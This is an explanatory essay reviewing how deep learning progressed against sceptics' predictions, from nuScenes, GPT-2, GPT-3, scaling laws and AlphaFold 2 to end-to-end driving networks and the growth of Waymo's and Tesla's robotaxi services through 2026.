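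Street scenes are a more relevant test for self-driving cars than photographs of animals and household objects. In March 2019 the self-driving company Aptiv released nuScenes, which contains 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each through Boston and Singapore. Programs have to locate ten kinds of object in three dimensions. Their score, out of 100, rewards both finding objects and avoiding false reports, as KITTI's does. Aptiv's baseline, a fast lidar network, scored about 30. The winner of the first contest, from the Chinese company Megvii, reached about 53 that summer, and a University of Texas network called CenterPoint reached 58 in 2020. Programs that used only cameras scored about 30 in 2019 and 48 by 2022.

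Scores usually climb quickly when a dataset is new, because the first entry is seldom anyone's best effort, so the jump from 30 to 53 exaggerates the pace of progress. A score of 58 out of 100 is also far below what a detector that misses almost nothing would get, though a car sees each object many times and the test includes distant and partly hidden ones. On these figures, perception for driving was improving steadily in 2019 and 2020 but was still not good enough by itself. That shortfall is consistent with either a delay in robotaxis or a stall in progress, but the steady improvement is consistent only with a delay.

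### GPT-2

Given the beginning of a sentence, a language model estimates the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In training, the right answer is the word that followed in the original text, so nobody has to label the data.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* reported that it could answer questions, translate and summarise at a rudimentary level without any training on those tasks. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared misuse. In August two master's students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated it with about $50,000 of free cloud computing, and OpenAI released the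 full model that November.

Most sceptics found the announcement of GPT-2 more ridiculous than the program itself. Melanie Mitchell called one headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought, but she found GPT-2's text astoundingly humanlike. She wrote that comparing a much cruder language model with GPT-2 was like comparing a dripping tap with Niagara Falls. Piekniewski did not share her admiration, and called GPT-2 a "gibberish manufacturing machine" that understood nothing of what it generated. Hackaday's *AI poised to turn the internet into gibberish* (2019) also used the word "gibberish", but concluded that the program would inevitably produce coherent text "sometime very soon".

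Many GPT-2 samples could fairly be called gibberish, as they became incoherent after a paragraph or two. But Piekniewski missed the trend. The largest published language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 1.5 billion in less than a year, and each had been better than the last. GPT-2's training also resembled the method he had recommended for vision in 2018.

### The scaling law

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study of how much language models improve as they get larger. They trained many transformers, from tiny ones up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded the loss of each. The loss is the average, over a long text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word (or fragment) that came next. A model that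 gave every correct word a probability of 10 per cent would have a loss of 2.3. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

When a model had enough training text and trained for long enough, its loss depended on its number of parameters, N, in a simple way:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Similar formulas held for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for the amount of computation, with an exponent of 0.050. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. For a model the size of GPT-2, the fraction in brackets is about 58,700 and the loss is 2.30. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the fraction is about 500 and the loss is 1.60. The typical probability assigned to the correct next word therefore rises from 10 to 20 per cent.

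The formula confirms Piekniewski's point that returns diminish, since halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which still sets out these exponents, notes that each doubling lowers the loss by only a few percent. But the returns were predictable, so a company could estimate in advance what a larger model would achieve and decide whether to pay for it. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening at the largest sizes they tried, although they noted that it eventually must because the loss cannot fall below zero.

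His other complaint was that researchers had to keep redesigning their networks. For transformers, shape mattered very little. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Data needs were also manageable. A model eight times larger needed only about five times as much text, and the web held far more than anyone had used.

Later work revised the exact numbers. As *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) recounts, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a similar law in 2022 with different coefficients, and the form of the curve can depend on a network's design and size. DeepMind's version implied that developers should increase training text as fast as parameters, and that the big models of 2020 had been trained on too little text. This changed the recommended way to scale models but not the basic finding.

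The argument has a gap, though. A lower loss means a model predicts the next word better, but nobody had shown that a drop from 2.3 to 1.6 would make it noticeably more useful. OpenAI's next model was a test of whether it would.

### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2 and about ten times as many as its largest comparable predecessor. At the time, researchers usually adapted a trained language model to a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead left the weights unchanged and put examples of the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues.

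A prompt might contain an instruction to translate English into French, ten English words with their French translations, and an eleventh English word with no translation. A model that is good at continuing text will continue with the French for the eleventh word. It has learned the task in the sense that the examples change what it predicts, but the network itself has not changed, and the model starts afresh with the next prompt. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 words and word fragments at once, enough for between 10 and 100 examples of most tasks.

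| Test | Instruction only | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA, questions about a passage (score out of 100) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |

GPT-3's 71.2 per cent on TriviaQA matched or beat the best systems that had trained specially for the test and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. On CoQA, GPT-2 had scored 55, more than 35 points behind the best specialised program, and GPT-3 closed most of that gap. These big improvements came from what looks like a modest change in loss.

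Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters upwards, to see where the gains came from. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly with size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples, because larger models made better use of them. The weak spots included some reading-comprehension tests and tests of whether one statement follows from another. Because the training text might have contained copies of test questions, the group also checked whether this had affected the scores. It found little effect on most tests and dropped or flagged the scores that looked suspect.

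GPT-3 got less attention from specialists than its scores deserved. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had been experimenting with the models, recalls in the essay *Scaling hypothesis* "remarkably little interest from researchers" when the paper appeared. Journalists gave it much more attention later that summer.

Rodney Brooks was unimpressed by either group. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, classed GPT-3 among the year's "overhyped stupidities" and repeated a colleague's comparison of it to a ouija board, in which people see what they wish to see. He cited a Guardian essay credited to GPT-3 that the newspaper's editors had assembled from eight separate attempts. He also cited examples collected by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in which the program's continuation of a simple story showed no grasp of what the words meant. He predicted that its "random rants" would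 keep it out of any serious product.

Brooks's more interesting objection drew on Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who pointed out in 1956 that a machine could in principle pass for intelligent by looking up a prepared response to every possible input. Brooks thought GPT-3 was such a machine, and that it had only needed "more and bigger computers". A reader replied under the post that GPT-3 could do arithmetic nobody had trained it to do. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues reported that the model, given examples, got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right. When they searched the training text for 2,000 of those sums, they found only 17, so GPT-3 cannot have looked up most of its correct answers. But it still got a fifth of the sums wrong, and a child who understood addition would do better with pencil and paper, so Brooks and his reader each had a point.

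Brooks in effect conceded that scaling works when he said that an old idea had begun to work because computers got bigger. The people at OpenAI would have agreed with him on that point.

Piekniewski (2020), in his review of the year, *AI Update, Late 2020*, did not mention GPT-3, the result that mattered most for the field's future, though it had come out seven months earlier. He was still judging the whole field by cars and cameras. He sensed "a feeling of decline in the air" and gave as a typical example an automatic camera that mistook a bald head for a football. He wrote that the real winter would come once everyone realised that self-driving cars were not coming soon, and that money would then freeze for many years.

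He deserves credit for one prediction, that cost would limit the growth in computing power. That growth did slow sharply for a time. By one estimate, training GPT-3 took only about 1.5 times as much computation as training AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. The gain came largely from using that computation on text instead of Go.

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a chain's sequence cheaply, but finding its shape in the laboratory may take months or years. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that try to predict the shape from the sequence. The organisers hand out sequences whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can tune a program to the answers, which was the worry with ImageNet.

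The main measure is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one, calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of their true positions, and average the four percentages. An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. If 70 per cent are within 1 angstrom, 90 within 2, 98 within 4 and 100 within 8, the score is 89.5. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

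DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 and won with its program AlphaFold. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, in his blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, describes a comfortable lead over the second-placed Zhang group on proteins with unfamiliar shapes, the hardest category, where AlphaFold's median GDT was just under 60. In November 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold 2 scored a median of about 87 in the same category, some 25 points above the next best entry, and about 92 across all the proteins. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 226*, gives its average error as around 1.6 angstroms. The organisers said in a press release, quoted in IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*, that about two-thirds of the predictions were as accurate as laboratory experiments.

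AlQuraishi works on protein structure prediction and had competed against the first AlphaFold. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he wrote that he had not expected scores above 90 until late in the 2020s. His account is strong evidence of how unexpected the result was, because he was a rival admitting that his own forecast was wrong by most of a decade.

Brooks called AlphaFold 2 "a real push forward" but denied that it solved the problem. He wrote that it did very well on some proteins and very badly on others, and that nobody could tell which without already knowing the answer. That last point was mistaken, because the program estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, and biologists have come to depend on those estimates. He was right that a single protein's shape leaves a great deal unexplained. Clark quoted a structural biologist who said that working out how the many parts of a working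 machine fit together was still a big challenge.

Piekniewski admitted that he was no expert, then argued that folding a protein in three dimensions appears to be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. He therefore doubted that DeepMind had solved it. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases of a mathematical problem. Proteins in living cells do fold, usually within seconds, and a program that predicts their shapes to within an atom's width is useful even if it fails on invented chains. His complaint about cost was stronger, since DeepMind lost $649 million in 2019. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

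Brooks also wrote that AlphaFold 2 did not advance AI or machine learning "at all". It was a specialised system, and its designers built in a good deal of biology, including comparisons with related proteins from other species, so its success is not evidence of general intelligence. It is still strong evidence against a stall, because the task was old, the test was blind and the measure had not changed.

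### Brooks's next big thing

In 2018, Brooks predicted that a "next big thing" in AI, "beyond deep learning", would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that somebody would already be working on it and that papers about it would already exist. Three years later, with GPT-3 available, he saw no real candidates. For a while he thought it might be a combination of neural networks and hand-written symbols.

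Brooks (2026) counts the prediction as correct in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Large language models became the next big thing in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The key paper, on the transformer, dates from June 2017. Brooks says he was lucky with the year and had no idea in 2018 that the next big thing would be language models.

The prediction's date and its remark about existing papers hold up. The words "beyond deep learning" don't fit language models, which are larger deep networks with weights fitted to a great deal of data, and which no one in 2018 would have called anything other than deep learning. Read strictly, the prediction is still open until the end of 2027.

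Two of his neighbouring predictions should be read with the same care. In January 2021 he counted his forecast of press stories about the end of deep learning as fulfilled because The Economist and others had accepted that deep learning had been oversold, which is a weaker claim than that it was ending. He was harder on himself about investors, admitting that many had seen past the hype sooner than he predicted.

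### What the results refute

Piekniewski's claim that deep learning does not scale was wrong in general. It was a reasonable suspicion about image classifiers in early 2018, but Facebook's Instagram result had made it doubtful by the end of May, and by early 2020 a published formula contradicted it. He also forecast that "software 2.0" would collapse as expert systems had done, and this was wrong for the same reason. Nobody could write one set of rules to answer trivia questions, translate and add, but a network trained on raw text did all three.

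People who predicted only a slower phase for the field, such as Noel Sharkey with his "AI autumn", were also wrong about deep learning, though not everybody could have known. ImageNet and GPT-2 were public in 2019, but most of the articles about a coming winter appeared before GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, which the optimists of the time did not predict either.

The results up to 2020 did not answer the complaint about rare situations, including Marcus's doubts about surprises and Piekniewski's about averages that hide ridiculous mistakes. GPT-3's 71 per cent on general knowledge was a strong result, but a car that read only 71 per cent of traffic lights correctly would be unusable. A language model can often be wrong and still be useful if a person reads its output, whereas the cars had to be right nearly all the time with nobody checking. Neither a falling average loss nor a blind test on proteins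 shows that a network has become dependable in cases that were rare in its training data.

The results also don't show that the robotaxi deadlines were realistic. In 2020, it was an open question whether training on huge amounts of data would work for driving as it had for text.

Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3. In a May 2026 talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called November 2025 an inflection point, especially for writing software, and counted five changes in which model people considered the best, with the lead moving among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Programmers now give whole jobs to coding agents, which are language models that write code, run it and fix what fails. Brooks still thinks that hype has outrun the technology. In January 2026 he complained that the models have no lasting memory beyond the text they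 are given, and he expected that most uses would need other machinery, much of it not yet invented, to constrain them. This criticism is much milder than his 2021 prediction that no serious product would include such a model, and hundreds of millions of people now use them.

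## Learned driving systems since 2023

In May 2018 Piekniewski doubted that anyone still believed end-to-end deep learning could solve driving. By the end of 2025, Tesla, Waymo and the British start-up Wayve were all training their driving software end to end. Whether this refutes him depends partly on what "end-to-end" means. Dragomir Anguelov, a senior researcher at Waymo, said in an interview that it describes a way of training rather than a design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. End-to-end training uses the error in the final driving decision to adjust the weights in every part of the system, however many parts there are. In a stricter sense, the term means a single network from camera to controls, like NVIDIA's steering network of 2016.

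### One network at Tesla and Wayve

Tesla has gone furthest towards the strict version. In 2023 Musk livestreamed a drive around Palo Alto with version 12 of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. According to InsideEVs, he said that no line of code told the car to slow down for speed bumps, give cyclists room or stop at stop signs. Tesla wrote in its release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, that one network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for city streets. Piekniewski had been pretty certain that this kind of "software 2.0" would collapse.

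Elluswamy (2025), who runs AI at Tesla, explained the design in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. The network receives video from seven or eight cameras, the planned route, and the car's speed and other motion data. It outputs the next steering and acceleration commands without a separate program first listing the vehicles or road edges. The network can also output such a list, a three-dimensional model of the scene, or a plain-language reason for a decision. Engineers use these for training and debugging, but only the control commands move the car.

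Elluswamy's main reason for abandoning separate modules was that people's driving preferences are hard to write down. One of his videos shows a car crossing into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A programmer would have to weigh driving through the puddle against using the oncoming lane, and the right balance changes with visibility and traffic. He also said, as Uber's IntentNet researchers had, that separate modules lose information, including how uncertain the software is about what it has detected.

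The training examples come from customers' driving. Most of it is uneventful, so Tesla picks out rare scenes, including those in which the driver did something the network had not predicted. To show the result, Elluswamy played a video in which a car ahead spins on a highway, hits a barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla brakes, at roughly 4 metres per second squared, before the other car reaches the barrier. But Tesla chose the video, and one success does not show how often the network misjudges similar scenes.

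Tesla uses no lidar, radar or detailed maps. Elluswamy did not describe a separate program that checks the network's commands. In customers' cars, the supervising driver checks them.

Wayve also trains a single model for the whole driving task, working mainly from camera images. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, contrasts this with the older practice of breaking driving into parts and engineering most of them by hand, and the company argues that its model adapts more easily to new cities. Understanding AI noticed that Wayve's diagram also contains a "safety expert sub-system". In 2024 Wayve described an emergency reflex that it trains in simulation and that could use other sensors, but it has explained little about how this works. The model may therefore be less uniform than Wayve's description suggests. Wayve raised $1 billion in 2024, so it has a reason to stress how different its approach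 is.

### EMMA and driving as text

Waymo's researchers tried something close to the strict version too. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, adapted a small version of Gemini, Google's model that reads images and text and writes text. It works as follows:

1. Cameras on all sides of the car supply images. The network gets no lidar data and no detailed map.
2. A text prompt gives a direction, such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions as pairs of coordinates.
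3. The network can first write out its reasoning: the weather and road layout, the important objects and their positions, what those objects are doing, and a broad decision such as "keep speed, then brake".
4. It writes the path the car should take as more coordinates. In one example it gives 25 points covering the next five seconds.
5. Other software converts the path into steering and acceleration.

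The only training label for the path is where the car actually went, so nobody has to label paths by hand. Automatic tools generated the example reasoning. Writing out the reasoning improved the planned paths by 6.7 per cent, although describing the weather and road made no difference.

Waymo had 203,117 hours of driving to train on, while NVIDIA had 72 in 2016. Waymo also started from Gemini, a network that had already learned from text and images from the internet. Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of this pretraining on nuScenes, the collection of street scenes from Boston and Singapore. Over three seconds, the planned path was on average 0.37 metres from the human driver's when the network started from random weights, 0.32 metres when it started from Gemini, and 0.29 metres when it also trained on Waymo's own data.

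These gains are less impressive than they look, because an earlier network that received no images, only the car's own recent motion and route, had an average error of 0.35 metres. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that software can handle many nuScenes scenes just by continuing the car's past path. On a harder five-second test, EMMA's error was 0.54 metres with the extra data and written reasoning, and 0.68 metres without either. The best rival, which used lidar and human labels, had an error of 0.63 metres.

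EMMA was a research prototype that could consider at most four video frames. A version built for speed processed three frames a second, so a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover 4.6 metres between frames. The network could also list the objects around the car, but nothing guaranteed that its chosen path would agree with the list. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that a design like EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

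### What Waymo put in its cars

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the software in its fleet, which keeps some of EMMA's ideas but splits the work among three networks. The first, a fast sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and a set of embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. The second, a vision-language model trained with Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the model can prompt the car to turn round. The third, the world decoder, uses the outputs of the other two to predict how other road users will move and to choose the car's path.

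Waymo trains all the networks together, so training to reduce errors in the path also adjusts the first two networks. Engineers can still inspect the list of objects, which they could not do if the networks passed only embeddings to each other. The full-size networks are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to copy their outputs, a technique called distillation.

A validation layer outside these networks checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and it can block a dangerous one. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as AI-based, so it is more than a set of hand-written rules. Waymo also still uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, and treats the map as one more input. It found vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging where objects are.

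Waymo argues that its mileage has settled the dispute over whether cameras alone are enough. Its cars have always carried lidar, however, so their record shows that a car can drive itself with lidar but doesn't show that lidar is necessary. The company published no test that measures how much lidar, maps or the validation layer contributes.

| System | Input | Output | Training data | Outside the network |
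|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2016 | One front camera | One steering value | 72 hours of driving | Speed control, human driver |
| Tesla, version 12 onwards | 7 or 8 cameras, route, the car's motion | Steering and acceleration, with optional extras | Selected clips from customers' cars | Supervising driver in customers' cars |
| Wayve | Mainly cameras | The whole driving task | Real driving and simulation | Little disclosed |
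| EMMA, 2024 | Cameras, route, past positions | Path, objects and lanes as text | Gemini's pretraining, 203,117 hours of driving | Conversion of the path to controls |
| Waymo's fleet, 2025 | Cameras, lidar, radar, maps | Objects, predicted movements, path | Gemini's pretraining, driving records, simulation | Validation layer |

The 2018 verdict was wrong in the broad sense, because the industry's leading developers now train this way. Whether it was wrong in the strict sense is still an open question, since Waymo tried a single network and rejected it for its cars, while Tesla says it uses one.

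### Scaling laws for driving

Waymo has also tested whether scaling works for prediction and planning in driving as it did for text. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers.

Waymo's perception software, rather than raw images, gave the networks the positions of road users, the lanes and the state of the traffic lights over the previous five seconds. Each network then predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds, choosing each small movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word. Baniodeh and colleagues measured the networks' error in the same way as for language models.

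With the best choice of network size and data for each amount of computation, C, the loss followed

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation removes. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44. Ten times the computation therefore calls for about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computation, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which helps when it has to run in a car.

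The floor is a reason for caution, because the curve was already bending towards it even though the experiments covered only a little more than a hundredfold range of computation. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether the floor came from the unpredictability of people's behaviour, too little data, or perception software that left out too much. If perception was the cause, a network that worked from raw sensor data might do better.

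A lower loss also had to mean better driving. In an open-loop test, such as EMMA's, the software proposes a path for a recorded scene, and nothing in the scene reacts to it. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated car, so its mistakes affect what happens next. Results from the two kinds of test can conflict. In Waymo's earlier ChauffeurNet experiment, the version that best matched human paths on recordings drove far worse in simulation than a version that matched them less closely.

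Baniodeh and colleagues therefore also tested the networks in 30-second simulated drives, in which some of the other road users could react. A drive failed if the network caused a collision or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training computation rose, again towards a floor. The result probably differs from ChauffeurNet's because the researchers changed only the scale, whereas earlier comparisons had mixed different designs. But Waymo ran the test in its own simulator, on scenes it had chosen, and counted timid driving together with crashes, so the trend can't be converted into a crash rate.

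The result is strong evidence that prediction and planning improve with data and computation, as language models do. It does not cover perception, which supplied the inputs and was the main worry of the pessimists of 2018.

### Miles between interventions

Tesla's engineers do not rely on open-loop scores either. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest of the problems he discussed, and warned that a network that does very well on recordings can still drive badly.

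The best-known outside measurement of Tesla's system comes from drivers who log their own trips. Fortune (2025) reported that they averaged 724 highway miles per critical intervention with version 13.2, up from 85 with versions of 12.5 released at most six months earlier. Musk posted that "this is what exponential improvement looks like", but two data points can't distinguish exponential from linear improvement. The figures do suggest a large improvement, unless drivers took the newer version on easier trips or became slower to intervene.

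The figures come from volunteer Tesla owners rather than the company, but the owners decide for themselves what counts as critical. Highways are also much simpler to drive than city streets. At one critical disengagement every 724 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, all on highways, would still have to prevent something serious about 17 times. The figure also isn't comparable with Waymo's disengagement rate in California, which came from trained safety drivers and used a different definition.

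### World models as simulators

Testing a network like Tesla's in a closed loop is difficult because the simulator has to produce new camera images whenever the car moves differently from the recorded drive. Hwang and colleagues identified the resources this takes as an obstacle to testing EMMA. Developers now use world models, networks that predict how a scene will change and often generate images of it.

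Tesla's version generates the views of all eight cameras together, in response to steering and braking. It can learn from bad driving as well as good, because it only has to learn what each action leads to. Engineers can rerun an old mistake with newer software. In one of Elluswamy's examples, the car originally passed rather close to a pedestrian, and with the newer software it moved away earlier. Engineers can also make a car that originally stayed in its lane cut across instead.

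In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large and varied set of videos (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's model can generate both camera images and lidar data, and can turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have detected. Engineers can also describe a scene in words, and Waymo showed simulations of its car encountering a tornado and an elephant.

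World models partly answer Piekniewski's 2019 objection that nobody can put unanticipated cases into a simulator. They can produce far more kinds of scene than engineers could build by hand, but someone still has to think of requesting an unusual case, such as an elephant. A simulated elephant may also not behave like a real one. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the start-up Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7 per cent, based on its own comparison of how the same software drives in simulation and on real roads. Other companies publish no comparable measure, and Waymo cites internal benchmarks that outsiders can't check.

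### How much a driving action can teach

Piekniewski's main technical objection, in the post VentureBeat reprinted, was that a driving action carries too little information to train on. Elluswamy describes the same problem at Tesla, where by his count the network must reduce about two billion tokens, or small pieces of data, from 30 seconds of input to just two, the next steering and acceleration. Like Piekniewski, he worries about spurious correlations.

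Driving networks can learn misleading coincidences from their training data, and developers have dealt with this partly by using more data. A chance pattern of shadows might mislead a network trained on NVIDIA's 72 hours of driving, but it is unlikely to hold across 200,000 hours. More data doesn't remove a coincidence that holds wherever people drive, such as the slowing before a stop sign that misled the version of ChauffeurNet trained only to copy human drivers.

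Developers have also trained networks to predict more. NVIDIA's network predicted one number for each image. In Waymo's scaling study, the network had to predict 176 movements for each example, covering eight road users. Pretraining on text and images also helps, because a network that can already recognise a police officer does not have to learn to do so from steering data.

Some researchers think that more recordings of actions will never be enough. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveVLA-W0*, call the problem a "supervision deficit", and found that large networks trained only to copy actions could do worse than smaller, specialised ones. Their remedy is to have the network also predict camera images. It trains on a combined loss:

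L = L_action + α × L_image

where α sets how much weight the image prediction gets. To predict the next image well, the network has to learn how other cars move and how the view changes as its own car turns. When it drives, it skips the picture and produces only the action, so the extra work does not slow the car down.

Li and colleagues report that image prediction helped more as the training set grew, up to 70 million frames. They measured how far the planned path was from the recorded one, and how often it led to a collision, in 100 difficult scenes. The test set was small and the system was not tested on a road, but the experiment supports the diagnosis Piekniewski made seven years earlier.

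It also closely resembles his proposed solution, which was to predict the entire sensory input along with the action. He had already tried predicting the sensory input with the Predictive Vision Model, which learned from unlabelled video by predicting what would come next. In *Unsupervised Learning from Continuous Video in a Scalable Predictive Recurrent Network*, Piekniewski, Laurent and colleagues (2016) reported that the model matched or beat the best tracking programs of the time at following an object filmed by a moving camera.

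The resemblance is more in the goal than the method. Each unit of Piekniewski's model learned from its own local prediction errors, because he distrusted training that sends one error signal back through many layers. Li and colleagues use the kind of training he distrusted for their large transformers. Waymo and Tesla have described their image-generating models mainly as simulators, a different use from the one he had in mind.

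Other researchers were already using prediction within deep learning when Piekniewski presented it as a new paradigm to replace deep learning. In *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016) trained a deep network to predict future video frames and found that it learned useful information about the objects in them without labels.

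## Robotaxi services from 2020 to 2026

Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in October 2020, and Cruise began selling driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. The industry started to shrink that autumn, and over the next two years several large companies gave up on robotaxis while Waymo grew.

### The closures of 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 Oreskovic wrote that the next thing to watch was whether a big technology or car company would give up on self-driving, which would probably set the industry back. Eight days later Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the Pittsburgh start-up they had funded together. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off, and he shifted spending to driver assistance. Aurora, which had taken over Uber's self-driving unit, lost more than 85 per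 cent of its market value between 2021 and late 2022.

Cruise's collapse began on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her as well. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after a crash, dragging the woman about 20 feet. As in the Uber crash, a perception error triggered a rule that made the outcome worse.

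Cruise did not at first tell regulators about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors then halted the service nationwide. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business, saying that the market was getting more competitive and that growth would take too much time and money. Technical problems, a lack of candour and financial pressures therefore all contributed to Cruise's failure, but nobody outside GM can say how much each contributed.

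In October 2023, Filip Piekniewski counted six self-driving companies out of business and three struggling after investment of roughly $100 billion, according to Marcus's *I lost my license*. Marcus thought Piekniewski could well be right that the end was near. If Alphabet gave up on Waymo, he expected a self-driving winter across the industry, though not a permanent one. *Autonomous Vehicles* (DSHR's Blog, January 2024) already called the situation an "autonomous vehicle winter". That was a fair description of the investors' mood and of most of the companies, but not of Waymo, which had given more rides in 2023 than ever before.

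### Waymo's growth

Waymo provided more than 700,000 rides in 2023 and more than four million in 2024, according to Krietzberg's *Progress & Predictions 2025*. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 15 million.

| Date | Paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 |
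| March 2026 | about 500,000 |
| October 2026 | more than 500,000 |

Waymo's weekly ride total grew tenfold in 22 months, doubling about every seven months, and then hardly changed for the next seven months. TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* reports the October figure and Waymo's target of a million rides a week by the end of the year. Waymo would have had to double its weekly rides in about two months to reach that target.

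Waymo's service area kept expanding while the number of rides levelled off. The company operated in six metropolitan areas in February 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the number of cities to 14 in September, or 15 if San José counts separately from San Francisco. Waymo admitted new riders in stages, and announced on 14 October in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car.

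Waymo had about 1,500 cars in May 2025. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown that adds up to at least 3,800 in September 2026, more than half of them in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. In late November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the whole fleet at 4,488, although another report of the same recalls gave 3,871. Herger's own estimate of four million rides a month is too high. It assumes that cars everywhere are as busy as those in San Francisco, and it works out to nearly twice the weekly rides Waymo reports.

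In January 2020 one of Brad Templeton's readers doubted Waymo's prospects, assuming it would add 20 square miles a year. By September 2026, according to the Bloomberg figures, Waymo covered about 1,600 square miles, so it had added on average more than ten times that much each year. In 2023 Marcus repeated a rumour that Waymo needed hand-written rules for each small stretch of road. If that were true, the company could hardly have opened eight new metropolitan areas in seven months. But the new areas are small, mostly 50 to 60 square miles with a few dozen to a hundred cars each, so they are weak evidence of how well the business works there.

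### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Brooks counts about 30 cars at first and at least seven accidents by October. Elon Musk promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, then reduced the target to doubling the fleet. In July he had said the service would probably cover half the American population by the end of 2025. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) puts the actual share at zero per cent.

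In January 2026 Tesla began offering some Austin rides with no employee in the car. The evidence about these rides is poor. *Self driving cars are still decades away*, a message-board thread that collects press reports, says that monitors followed in other cars and that Tesla quietly retreated within weeks. A car followed by a monitor is hardly a robotaxi, because the company still pays a person for every trip. Musk had meanwhile set a new condition of 10 billion miles driven by customers using Tesla's supervised software. The total was nearly 7.3 billion that month and was growing by about 1.5 billion every four months, so Tesla could expect to reach 10 billion in the late summer or autumn of 2026.

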